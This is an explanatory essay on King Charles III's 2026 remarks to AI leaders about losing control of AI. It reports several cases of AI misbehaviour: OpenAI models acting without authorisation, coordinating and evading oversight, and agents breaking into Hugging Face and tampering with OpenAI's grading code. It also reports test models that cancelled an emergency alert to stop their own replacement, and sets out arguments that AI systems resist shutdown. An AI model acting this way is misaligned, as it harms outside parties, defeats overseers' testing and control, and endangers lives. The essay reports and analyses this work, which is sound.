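# King Charles III's remarks to AI company leaders at Dumfries House, September 2026

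## The meeting at Dumfries House and the people in the room

On 17 September 2026, King Charles III gave a speech about artificial intelligence (AI) at Dumfries House, a country house in Ayrshire, south-west Scotland. His audience of about 30 executives, policymakers and researchers included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable AI systems in the world, and from Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that run such systems. The King told them that many people wanted reassurance that humanity would "not lose control of our destiny". He also spoke of the danger of AI "falling into the wrong hands", and asked his guests to consider what principles should guide the technology. The meeting eventually led to ten voluntary principles. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported their publication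 on 4 December.

A British monarch does not set policy, lobby or take sides on contested questions, and a Royal official had assured the news outlet Politico beforehand that the King would not offer his own views. The King can, however, bring people together. The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit*, a preview based on Politico's reporting, observed that executives who ignore most invitations accept his. *The king and AI* (2026), an AP news agency report published by ABC News, was more reserved about his role. It described him as an important figurehead whose comments on social issues can be influential, in a debate that is mostly about American companies and their Chinese competitors.

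The King's call for "sufficient means of control" probably drew attention more for its timing than for who made it, because the industry was already arguing publicly about the same issue that week. Earlier that month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned, warning that developers were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Koopman, 2026, *Musk skips King's AI safety summit with world's biggest tech chiefs*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling for companies to deliberately slow their development of more capable AI in a coordinated way. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. President Trump dismissed the idea (Gioino, 2026, *King Charles III holds court with AI's biggest players*), and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also criticised it. The day before the meeting, OpenAI reported six incidents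 of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its own models, which included acting without authorisation, coordinating with other models and evading oversight.

The meeting also came while a technology deal between the United States and the United Kingdom, announced during Trump's state visit in September 2025, was suspended after trade disagreements. Matt Clifford, who wrote the British government's AI action plan, had just stepped down as chair of ARIA, a state research funder, to take a job at Anthropic. The Next Web concluded that the King's gathering was starting to look like "the channel that still functions". That seems too strong, because a private conversation cannot replace a trade agreement, and the government's AI Security Institute, which AP called well regarded, still existed.

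### The house, the hosts and the format

Dumfries House is the headquarters of the King's Foundation, a charity for education, traditional crafts and the regeneration of communities. The Next Web reports that Charles founded the charity in 1990, when he was Prince of Wales. The meeting therefore took place at the charity's venue rather than a government one, although ministers were invited.

Accounts differ slightly on who ran the event. Stanciuc (2026), in *King Charles to tell AI leaders to keep the technology in the service...*, lists four organisers: the King's Foundation, the King's Trust (his charity for young people), the Sustainable Markets Initiative (a body he set up to push businesses towards greener practices) and the Ditchley Foundation. Other reports mention only Ditchley. The two versions are compatible, since Ditchley ran the discussions and later developed the text of the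 principles, which mattered most for the outcome.

Ditchley is an independent British charity, with no royal status, that has held off-the-record discussions of international affairs for decades. It had already held a conference on AI and national security, in person and online. The programme for that conference put even the closing briefing and its question session under the "Ditchley Rule", the foundation's own confidentiality rule. The argument for this confidentiality is that people speak more candidly without an audience. The drawback is that outsiders cannot check what anyone said. The Next Web pointed out that they therefore cannot tell whether such a meeting is "convening or lobbying", which depends on the conversation.

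The King spoke first, and Huang gave a speech after him. The delegates then considered whether a shared set of principles could guide the future use of AI. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), published in December, gives this as the purpose of the meeting. O'Sullivan (2026) described the same purpose in *King warns of 'existential dangers' posed by artificial intelligence* on the afternoon of 17 September, so the idea of common principles was there from the start and was not added later to fit the result.

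The full text of the King's opening remarks is public, but the closed-door discussion that followed is known mainly by its topic. No agenda or guest list was published before the event, and no report was promised afterwards. The Next Web expected that the public might learn only that the meeting had happened. However, Buckingham Palace gave extracts of the speech to the news agency Reuters in advance, and the Royal Family then published the full text, as Stan (2026) reports in *We will not lose control of our destiny*.

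### Who attended

Politico had reported that around 30 guests were expected, and Bloomberg gave about the same figure on the day. AP named only four of them. The table shows what the reports establish about those four and the other guests.

| Guest | Role | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive of Nvidia | Present; spoke after the King |
| Demis Hassabis | Chair of Google DeepMind | Present; photographers caught him walking in with the King and Huang |
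| Sarah Friar | Chief financial officer of OpenAI | Present, according to AP |
| Kanishka Narayan | UK minister for AI, the first at cabinet level | Present, according to AP |
| One or more people from Anthropic | "Senior representatives", in Koopman's words | Present, according to Stan and O'Sullivan; no name |
| One or more people from Cohere, a Canadian AI company | "Senior representatives" | Koopman reports that the company sent them; no names |
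| An adviser to the Pope | Not stated | Present, according to O'Sullivan; no name |
| Delegates from China | Not stated | Koopman expected them on the day |

The papal adviser was very likely Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI. One of Politico's sources had named him as a guest, but Benanti declined to comment. Musk stayed away, despite having backed calls for more oversight of advanced AI.

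Anthropic had somebody senior at Dumfries House, and it is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that this was Tino Cuéllar, its chief global affairs officer. AP cited only a Buckingham Palace statement that listed an Anthropic representative among those expected. Koopman quotes Cuéllar as saying that Anthropic was "honoured to take part in the discussion", but he was speaking for the company and could have issued the statement without attending. He would have been a natural choice. Anthropic created his job for him and describes it as leading its work on policy, international engagement and relations with governments worldwide. He had previously been a judge on the Supreme Court of California and president of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institution for international affairs.

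The label "AI chiefs", which many headlines used, therefore fits the group only loosely. Scripps News' *The king and AI* (2026) went further, introducing the same AP report by saying that the King had sat down with "the CEOs of some of the world's most powerful AI companies". Of the four people AP names, only Huang is a chief executive, and Nvidia's main business is selling the hardware on which other companies train their models. Hassabis comes close to the label as a founder and the chair of his company. Friar runs the finances at OpenAI, which Altman heads. Narayan is a politician, and the wider group included researchers and at least one adviser on ethics.

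Who attended matters because the King was asking for reassurance about how companies develop AI, and decisions on whether to train a more powerful model or hold one back are made at the very top of a company. AP's list includes no serving chief executive from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The guests could take a message back, and Hassabis could give it considerable authority, but the meeting did not bring together the heads of all the leading laboratories.

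### The King's earlier dealings with AI

Charles had spoken about AI to an international audience nearly three years earlier, in a video message to the British government's AI Safety Summit. The summit opened on 1 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the Second World War codebreaking centre, with representatives of nearly 30 countries, including the United States, France and China, alongside AI companies and civic groups. The King could not attend because of a state visit to Kenya, so he recorded the message at Buckingham Palace.

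Much of the message was enthusiastic. According to LBC's *King warns of urgent need to 'combat significant risks of powerful AI'* (2023), the King compared the rise of powerful AI with the discovery of electricity, the splitting of the atom and the harnessing of fire. He hoped it might help to treat or even cure cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's, and bring nearer an era of clean energy. But he also said that AI was advancing towards models that "some predict could surpass human abilities, even human understanding", and that such great transitions brought unintended consequences. He said that people's privacy, their livelihoods and the security of democracies needed protection, and that everyone should share in the benefits. He called for a response like international cooperation on climate change, with "a sense of urgency, unity and collective strength".

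The 2026 speech follows broadly the same order as the 2023 one, moving from medical promise to danger and then to an appeal for cooperation, but the King described different dangers. The passages LBC quotes from 2023 don't mention AI in the wrong hands or AI taking life. The closest they come to a fear of losing control is the remark about human understanding, which the King attributed to "some" who predict it. By September 2026 he could point to warnings from the people who make the technology.

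Between the two speeches, the King met industry figures several times, mostly on ceremonial occasions. Huang, Altman and Apple's Tim Cook were among 160 guests at the Windsor Castle banquet for Trump's state visit in September 2025, according to TechCentral, a South African technology publication. That November, the King presented awards to Huang and other figures in AI and, according to The Next Web's preview, gave Huang a copy of his 2023 Bletchley address. This suggests that he thought its message still needed attention and wanted at least one executive to read it.

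In April 2026, during his own state visit to Washington, the King met Huang, Cook, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce, and Ruth Porat, the president of Google's parent company Alphabet. Reuters' account, which Hiru News in Sri Lanka carried, is mostly about money for young companies and doesn't mention AI safety. The King worried that firms that grow out of university research fall into a "terrible valley of death" before they find investors. When he told the executives that they were "all deadly competitors", Huang answered that no one had to die. The King replied, "Really?", and everyone laughed.

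Two of these contacts, the Bletchley message and the copy he gave to Huang, bear directly on what he said at Dumfries House. The banquet and the Washington meeting mainly show that he already knew some of the people he was inviting. Huang had been in his company three times in the twelve months before September 2026. It would therefore be wrong to describe the contacts as a three-year campaign on AI safety.

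### Loss of control, misuse, existential danger and AGI

Four terms recur in the speech or in the arguments around it, and people often run them together.

*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that affect them. *Misuse* is harm that people do with AI as their tool, for example by using it to make a weapon. A man who sets his dog on a neighbour misuses the dog, while an owner whose dog slips its lead in the park and ignores every call has lost control of it, although he wished nobody any harm. Better obedience training would help with the runaway dog, but it would not protect the neighbour and might even make the attack easier. Similarly, an AI system that did exactly what its user wanted would offer no protection against a user who wanted to kill people. The two dangers can also occur together, if someone deliberately or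 carelessly releases a system that nobody can then stop.

An *existential danger* is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. A war that killed millions would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. The King used the phrase more loosely, for technologies that fall into the wrong hands and serve "potentially catastrophic" ends, a description that also covers many disasters humanity would survive.

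*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is an AI system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. There is no agreed test for it, and the guests at Dumfries House disagreed about whether it already existed. Hassabis said on the day of the meeting that AGI was a few years away, while Huang had said about two weeks earlier that it had already arrived.

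## What the King said about losing control of "our destiny"

In the best-known words of the speech, "we will not lose control of our destiny", the King was describing a reassurance that other people wanted from the AI companies, not making that claim himself. He told the executives that people "who value deeply our humanity and its vital moral component" were "anxiously seeking your reassurance" on the point. The full sentence, which Stan quotes, ends with "or our souls".

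### The order of the speech

Press reports quote enough of the speech to reconstruct its outline, but not the place of every passage. The King probably opened by thanking "many of our greatest technological minds" for coming to consider the principles that "should – and must" guide AI. The News International's *Palace releases King Charles message as monarch warns AI leaders* (2026) quotes these lines without saying where they came, but speakers usually give their thanks first. In the longest unbroken passage, quoted in O'Sullivan, the King called the development of AI "both intriguing and deeply concerning", praised its use in medicine, passed on its makers' warning that it might one day take life, spoke of AI in the wrong hands, and asked about "sufficient means of control". AP also reports his appeal for international cooperation and his description of the executives' task as keeping AI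 in the service of people and nature. The sentence about "our destiny" could have come at several points, because the reports that quote it don't include the lines around it.

### A vow, a prediction or a request

The main verb in the King's sentence is "seeking". People who value humanity's moral side are seeking reassurance, and the word "your" makes the executives the ones who would give it. Everything after "that" is the content of the reassurance. On their own, the famous words could be a vow by the King, a prediction or a request to the companies, but a speaker can report what people want to be reassured about without vouching for it. If a nurse tells a surgeon that the family want reassurance that the operation will go well, the surgeon learns that the family are worried, but not what the nurse expects.

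The King's sentence is hard to read as a vow, because he attributed the wish to others instead of committing himself, and he has no authority over what AI companies build. A vow would also fit poorly with his question about whether controls would arrive "before it is all too late". The best argument for reading it as a vow is that "we" includes the King, and monarchs do sometimes speak for everyone. But "we" also includes the executives and the rest of humanity, and he could hardly promise on behalf of all of them.

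The prediction reading is a little better, because "will not" is a normal way to forecast something. But the King did not assert the forecast, and elsewhere he treated the outcome as open. He told the guests that decisions "taken at this formative time will shape the world" that later generations inherit. The palace evidently thought this line important. It was among the extracts that Reuters received in advance, according to Stanciuc, and the royal website uses it to summarise the speech in the list of related items below *The King's speech at the US State Banquet* (2025). The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that on 4 December the King again described the future as "ours to shape" and called the issue of responsible development "even more acute" than in September.

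The King gave the banquet speech exactly a year before the Dumfries House meeting, with Huang and Altman among his guests. He said that British and American scientists and engineers were together "shaping the world of tomorrow", and the only consequence he mentioned was prosperity. A toast to a visiting president is no place for warnings about technology, so the contrast is weak evidence that he changed his mind. But it does show that he chose to voice anxiety at Dumfries House, since he could discuss the same industry and the same future without it when the occasion called for that.

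The remaining reading, that the King was making a request, fits best. He described what some people want, and listeners routinely hear such statements as requests. When a father tells his teenage daughter "your mother is anxious to hear that you'll be home by ten", he is asking her to say that she will. The indirect form also suited the King's position, because a Royal official had said that the King would not offer his own views. By passing on other people's worries, he could raise the matter with the executives without formally taking a side. He had done something similar in 2023 with the idea of AI beyond human understanding, and he did it again at Dumfries House when he cited the people who build the technology.

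He was not entirely consistent about this. In the passage about the wrong hands he said, "if I may say so", that there "seems urgency" in considering the dangers, which is plainly his own opinion, politely expressed. He was also more direct about who had to act than he had been in the Bletchley message. There, LBC reports, he had put the duty to meet AI's challenges on "those with responsibility", which could have meant almost anyone. In 2026 he addressed some of those people in person and spoke of "your reassurance" and "the task before you".

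The King's request for reassurance in this sentence is fairly modest, though. A company might reassure people by removing the danger, by publishing good evidence that the danger is small, or by simply saying soothing things, which is much the easiest. An honest "we don't know yet" would serve an anxious public better than a confident statement with no evidence behind it, but it would not be reassuring. The sentence is therefore not enough on its own to serve as a demand for safety.

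The King didn't name the anxious people either. Gioino reports that António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, had warned that month that AI needed global coordination, and that lawmakers in Washington were discussing stronger federal oversight after Coxon's resignation, so the King might have had them in mind. His description awkwardly implies that people who don't feel this anxiety care less about humanity. Huang, for example, opposed a coordinated slowdown, but he could value humanity as much as anyone and disagree about how to protect it. The King probably didn't mean to insult anybody, since he also credited the people in the room with "thoughtful stewardship".

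### Destiny and souls

People lose control of their destiny when the choices that settle their future pass to someone or something else, even if the new decider chooses well. For example, the people of a colony do not control their destiny even if their governor is kind and the colony is peaceful and rich.

The word "souls" most naturally refers back to humanity's "vital moral component", which the King had mentioned earlier in the sentence, meaning conscience, judgement and the ability to care about other people. A listener can follow his point without believing in an immortal soul. Losing this moral component concerns what people become, not whether they control their destiny, and either loss can happen without the other. The people of the colony might remain as decent as they ever were, while a free nation can become cruel through its own votes and still be in full control.

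The King might have meant losing *control of* our souls or losing our souls altogether. The second reading is slightly more likely, because there is a comma before "or" and because "losing one's soul" is a set phrase. The phrase also echoes the Gospel of Mark, where Jesus asks what it profits a man to gain the whole world and lose his own soul. As Supreme Governor of the Church of England, the King must know the verse. It would suit an audience of AI company leaders, who have an enormous amount to gain, but whether he had it in mind is a guess.

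One way AI could damage souls in this sense is through "moral deskilling", which the philosopher Shannon Vallor described in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). She starts from the idea that people learn to act well by practice, much as they learn a craft. Someone who cares for a frail parent has to judge when to insist and when to give way, and slowly gets better at it. If a machine takes over the caring, the parent may be safe, but the son or daughter never acquires the skill or lets it fade. Vallor doesn't treat this as inevitable and, as her title indicates, thinks technology could also strengthen moral skills, for instance by giving people more time and help to practise them.

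Engineers can test whether an AI system stops when its operator tells it to, but they have no comparable test for whether a society is becoming callous or lazy in its judgement. Switching the system off also would not immediately restore skills that had faded. Better controls from the companies would therefore address only the half of the King's sentence that concerns destiny. Stanciuc's preview on the morning of the meeting quoted the sentence only as far as "destiny".

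### Sudden and gradual loss of control

The phrase about destiny resembles what AI researchers call *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. AP reported the meeting in the context of a debate over whether AI would soon be beyond people's ability "to rein it in". Researchers describe two main ways people could lose control.

In the sudden form, a capable AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they find they cannot stop it. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave an early version of the argument for this risk in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Suppose a developer trains a system to pursue some goal and the system becomes good at planning. Staying on helps with almost any goal, because a system that is off achieves nothing. Gaining more computing power helps too, and it may also help to hide things that would make the operators step in. This reasoning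 does not require the system to be conscious or to hate anyone. While the system is weak, the operators notice such behaviour and correct it. If it becomes better at hiding its behaviour than they are at detecting it, the first failure they see could be one they cannot undo.

Critics reply that this argument describes an idealised planner. They say real systems may not pursue any goal so single-mindedly, and developers can train them to accept correction. Both points are fair, but the outcome then depends on how well the training works, an empirical question that is uncomfortable to leave open.

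In the gradual form, people lose control without an AI rebellion. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence bit by bit as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. This is partly because institutions serve people in part out of need. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep them reasonably content, and a company that depends on its workers has to listen to them at least a little. If AI systems do the work and generate the revenue, those reasons weaken. Competition also discourages firms from holding back. A firm that insists on human judgement for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, even if the managers of both would have preferred to go more slowly. By the end of this process, the off switches might all still work, but people would lose too much by using them.

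Depending on a technology doesn't by itself mean losing control of the future. People already depend on things they can't switch off, such as the electricity grid. But AI systems, unlike a grid, could decide who gets a loan or what a minister reads in the morning. Voters and legislators could also notice the loss of control and reverse it, and supporters and sceptics of the gradual account disagree mainly about whether they would do so in time.

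The King's phrase covers both forms, since in either case humanity would no longer decide its own future. It also covers losing control to other people, which the researchers' term leaves out. The table compares four cases.

| Case | Loss of control, in the researchers' sense | Humanity loses control of its destiny |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system ignores its operators for an hour, and then they shut it down | Briefly | No |
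| A powerful AI system spreads beyond its operators' reach and nobody can stop it | Yes, suddenly | Probably |
| Societies hand over so many decisions to AI that they cannot take them back | Yes, gradually | Yes |
| A small group rules everyone else with AI that obeys it perfectly | No, because the group can still shut it down | Yes, for everyone outside the group |

Control by a small group is the important case. Engineers could solve every technical problem of AI control and still leave most of humanity without a say if a dictator and his staff, or the board of one very successful company, gave the orders. The King probably had at least part of this in mind, since he expressed concern about AI in the wrong hands as well as about what AI itself might do.

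His phrase is also vaguer than the technical term. We can only "lose" control of our destiny if we have it now, and it isn't obvious that we do. Nobody controls humanity's future as a whole, which depends on billions of choices, a few very powerful people and a lot of luck. A more careful version of the worry would be that people currently have some ability to notice mistakes and change course, and that AI could take this away. That is less memorable, but a company could at least try to show that it was protecting that ability.

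### The evidence that week

OpenAI had reported its six incidents only the day before, so the people in the room had real examples to draw on. The three kinds of behaviour that AP mentioned each affect a different part of control. Acting without authorisation is a failure of restraint. Evading oversight is worse in one respect, because operators can't correct what they can't see. Coordination between models matters because a natural way to supervise many AI systems is to have other AI systems monitor them, which is of little use if the monitors cooperate with the systems they are monitoring. Someone arguing that the sudden form of loss of control is possible could cite all three as early, small versions of the behaviour the theory describes.

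But OpenAI discovered these incidents and described them publicly. Six incidents are good evidence that the behaviour occurs, but an outsider can't judge from them how common it is without knowing the total number of tasks the models carried out, which must be vast. The count could also be too low, because a company can report only the evasions it detects, and a model that evaded oversight successfully would not be on the list.

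A much larger incident had occurred two months earlier, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) when some of them broke into Hugging Face, an outside company's platform for sharing AI models. In August, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had been communicating on a message board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

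OpenAI was testing the agents on cybersecurity, so their skill at breaking into computers is not surprising. The problem was that hundreds of them worked together to use that skill on a real company outside the test. Hugging Face had no part in deciding to run the agents and could not switch them off. In that limited sense, its staff lost control of something that affected them, even if OpenAI's staff could still shut the agents down.

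The agents METR studied seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored, and METR found little sign that they were after the answers themselves. They were certainly not plotting against humanity or trying to take over the world. But Omohundro argued that even systems with ordinary goals will cross lines if doing so helps achieve those goals, and wanting to know how a test is scored is an ordinary goal.

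In another part of the episode, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July, according to the company's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November in his newsletter *AI #195* (2026). They changed settings of the evaluation and obtained private code that OpenAI used for grading. This bears more directly on the reassurance the King was talking about, because companies decide whether a model is safe largely by testing it. If the model can interfere with the test, a good result is weaker evidence than it looks, and a company that passes the result on to an anxious public may be giving false reassurance in good faith.

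The break-in can also be seen as an ordinary failure of care. California took this view when it sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). If that is right, better safeguards could have prevented the attack, and people had neglected to control the agents more than they had lost the ability to do so. That would be more encouraging about the technology than about the companies. The break-in and the six incidents provide little evidence about the gradual form of loss of control. To judge that, one would want to know which decisions governments and companies had already handed to AI, and whether they had ever taken one back.

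## What the King said about AI taking life

The King told the executives that AI was already showing an "immense capacity to improve and save life", for example in medicine. But he said that the technology's own makers were "increasingly warning" of a danger. Their worry, as he described it, was that AI "risks developing darker capacities", including "perhaps even" the capacity to "take life". The News International prints that warning as one sentence, and Stan quotes it with the praise that came before it.

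The King was reporting a worry without endorsing it, as he did with the public's wish for reassurance. He also hedged it with "risks", which allows that AI might never develop such capacities, and "perhaps even", which marks killing as the most extreme of the makers' fears. Some outlets later dropped the attribution and so presented other people's fears as the King's own prediction.

The attribution added force as well as caution, because people rarely criticise their own products. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to pause AI development, had made a similar argument eight days earlier. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an AP report, quotes him as saying that "the very people building this technology" admit it could threaten humanity's future. The argument depends on the makers' honesty and judgement, and many people doubted both.

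In his next sentence, which began "In this regard", the King spoke of an urgent need to consider the dangers of "such technologies falling into the wrong hands", where people might use them in "potentially catastrophic ways".

### Who would do the killing

A capacity to take life doesn't settle who decides to kill. A kitchen knife has the capacity, and so does a tiger.

AI could take life in three ways. In *misuse*, a person decides to kill and AI helps, for instance by explaining how to make a biological weapon or by breaking into a hospital's computers. An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets itself once somebody has launched it. In a lethal case of *loss of control*, an AI system might kill people because they stood in the way of what it was trying to do, although nobody wanted any deaths.

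The remedy for autonomous weapons also differs from the remedy for misuse and loss of control. An army that has ordered such a weapon doesn't want it to refuse, so the restraint would have to come from law or military policy.

The King's wording best fits misuse, mainly because of its context. Doctors and scientists use AI to save lives in medicine, so the matching capacity to take life is most naturally read as one that somebody uses too. The phrase "in this regard" then links the warning to the wrong hands, which refers to people.

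The best argument that the King meant AI killing on its own initiative is his word "developing". He said that AI risked developing these capacities, not that anyone was building them, as if they might appear without anybody intending it. Many AI abilities do appear this way, since developers train a model on huge amounts of data and find out afterwards what it can do. But an unplanned ability may still do harm only when a person uses it. A model can pick up virology from its training data without being disposed to harm anyone, so the word is at most a hint.

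Autonomous weapons fit the King's remark least well, because armies order them deliberately and he mentioned neither armies nor weapons. But he may have picked up the phrase "take life" from the debate about them. UN Secretary-General Guterres has for years condemned machines with the "power and discretion to take lives" without human involvement.

So the speech leaves open whether anyone has to intend the deaths, and whether a national army that kills with AI counts as the wrong hands. The answer to the second question presumably depends on which country's army it is.

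### Coxon and his colleagues

The King named no one, so any link between his words and a particular warning is an inference. A link to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, is easy to infer. His post about the resignation passed 150 million views within two days, and AP gave the resignation as background to the Dumfries House meeting.

Coxon, who was 27, had worked on pretraining, the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though Fortune's headline places all three at "the lab". He told the news site Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months (*Scoop*, 2026).

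Coxon's central claim was that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before 2030. He added that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. Like the King, Coxon was reporting other people's beliefs, in his case those of his colleagues. If the King had this post in mind, he was therefore at least two steps from the evidence.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out Coxon's own argument. He said that the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, not that it was fake. He argued that researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. He told Axios that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners", and that models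 now detect when they are being tested, which makes them harder to check. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, reports that he thought preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

He said less about the danger itself. He wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns...* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI could grow "smart enough to kill us", and that its development didn't look very different from *The Terminator*. These remarks are all about AI that kills of its own accord. They explain more about how a system could become able to kill people than about why it would do so. Explaining why requires something like Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and resist being switched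 off.

Two of Coxon's former colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed him publicly. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes both at length. Evan Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, a figure that reflects his personal judgement. He also wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who works on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, wrote that human extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years". He added that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

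*Kong Charles ba KI-ledere ta grep for å unngå katastrofe* (King Charles asked AI leaders to act to avoid catastrophe), a report from the Norwegian news agency NTB in the engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, traces the debate to warnings from two unnamed Anthropic developers. One must be Coxon, and the other is probably Hubinger or Marks. Hubinger's reply got more attention, but the report says that extinction could come within a few years, which is closer to what Marks wrote.

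People outside Anthropic also voiced support. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, said recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk, according to Constantin (2026) in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. OpenAI's head of research, Jakub Pachocki, had published his own concerns for humanity earlier that week.

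The word "increasingly" needs some care, because the basic warning was not new. Fortune (2026), in an analysis of why Coxon's post spread so widely, counts at least four occasions since 2023 when more senior people had said much the same. In May 2023, for instance, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, which called for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By September 2026, more employees were speaking, they were giving dates and percentages, and many more people were listening.

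### What the company heads told the G7

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had also warned heads of government in person. On 17 June 2026 they joined the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, for a working lunch at Évian-les-Bains in France. The lunch was closed to the press, but Axios' *New global order* (2026) confirmed some of the remarks.

Altman told the leaders not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", because no single company should make the decisions. He asked for an international forum to set testing standards and analyse the risks impartially. Hassabis said humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity", a supposed point at which AI improves so quickly that nobody can foresee what follows. He was hopeful about it, if people "get this right", and wanted a US-led standards body. Amodei urged the democracies to stay together. Capacity's *Tech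 titans caution G7* (2026) reports that he wanted controls on who could use the most advanced models, limits on the chip trade that would shut out China, and cooperation on the gravest risks, which he listed as cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence.

They also argued that the matter was urgent. Amodei thought AI would surpass people at everything within one to two years, and Altman expected "systems with astonishing power" in about the same time. Hassabis thought it would take three to five years.

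None of the three is on record as saying at that lunch that AI might kill people by itself. Amodei came closest when he mentioned bioterrorism, but that is misuse. Their remarks therefore fit the King's sentence about the wrong hands, while Coxon, Hubinger and Marks fit the sentence about taking life better. He may well have had both groups in mind. If so, he joined two different worries with "In this regard", and responded to a warning about AI that kills on its own by talking about bad people getting hold of it. Keeping a company's models away from terrorists would not address Hubinger's worry.

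### Evidence that AI could help people kill

Biological weapons are the most studied kind of misuse, because one successful attack could kill enormous numbers of people. Anthropic reported an early trial in its *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025). Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while another could also use Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The internet group's plans scored 25% on average and the Claude group's scored 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. Anthropic released the model with stricter protections, saying it could not rule out the need for them.

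Turning a plan into a weapon, however, takes laboratory skills that are hard to learn from text. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models on laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, against 6.6% of the group that had only the internet, so the models gave no measurable advantage on the main test. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62.

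The two results are compatible, because AI in 2025 could improve a novice's plan considerably without giving the novice the practical skills to carry it out. The laboratory trial is the better guide to whether a beginner could have made something, and its result is reassuring about that summer's models. It is much less reassuring about the models of September 2026, which were a good deal more capable, and it provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills.

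*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a real cyberattack in which a group that the company linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and reported that the attackers succeeded in a small number of cases. They were after information, and there is no sign that anyone was hurt. But cyberattacks can lead to deaths. In June 2025 King's College Hospital, a London hospital trust, confirmed that a patient had died during a 2024 attack on its blood-testing supplier, and that a long wait for a test result had contributed to the death. That attack had no known connection with AI. Together, the two cases make lethal misuse of AI plausible, although neither is an example of it.

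### Evidence on weapons that choose their targets

AI already helps to kill people in war, so the open question for weapons is how much of the decision people still make. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, describes the use of AI in drones in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). Pilots steer small attack drones by radio, and jamming or terrain often cuts the signal near the target. With AI guidance, the pilot picks the target and the software flies the last stretch alone. Bondar reports that this raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20% to about 70–80%. These are field estimates, not results from a controlled trial, but the effect is so large that there is little doubt the guidance improves accuracy.

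In that arrangement a person still chooses whom to attack. Letting the software choose is only a small technical step further, and jamming gives both sides a reason to take it, since a pilot who has lost contact with a drone can't approve its attacks. There is much less evidence that armies have routinely taken this step.

Amodei had warned about this in February 2026, when he refused to let the US Defense Department use Anthropic's models in fully autonomous weapons and said that the most advanced AI was "simply not reliable enough" for them. He was worried that the machines would make mistakes. That is a serious objection to a weapon, but unreliability is a lack of capacity, so "darker capacities" would be an odd way to describe it.

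### Evidence that AI might kill on its own account

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reports the most direct test. Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put 16 models from several companies into invented workplace scenarios. In one, an executive who plans to replace the model is trapped in a server room with too little oxygen. An automatic alert goes out to the emergency services, which the model can cancel, though its instructions allow this only for false alarms. Most of the models cancelled the alert at least some of the time, leaving him to die.

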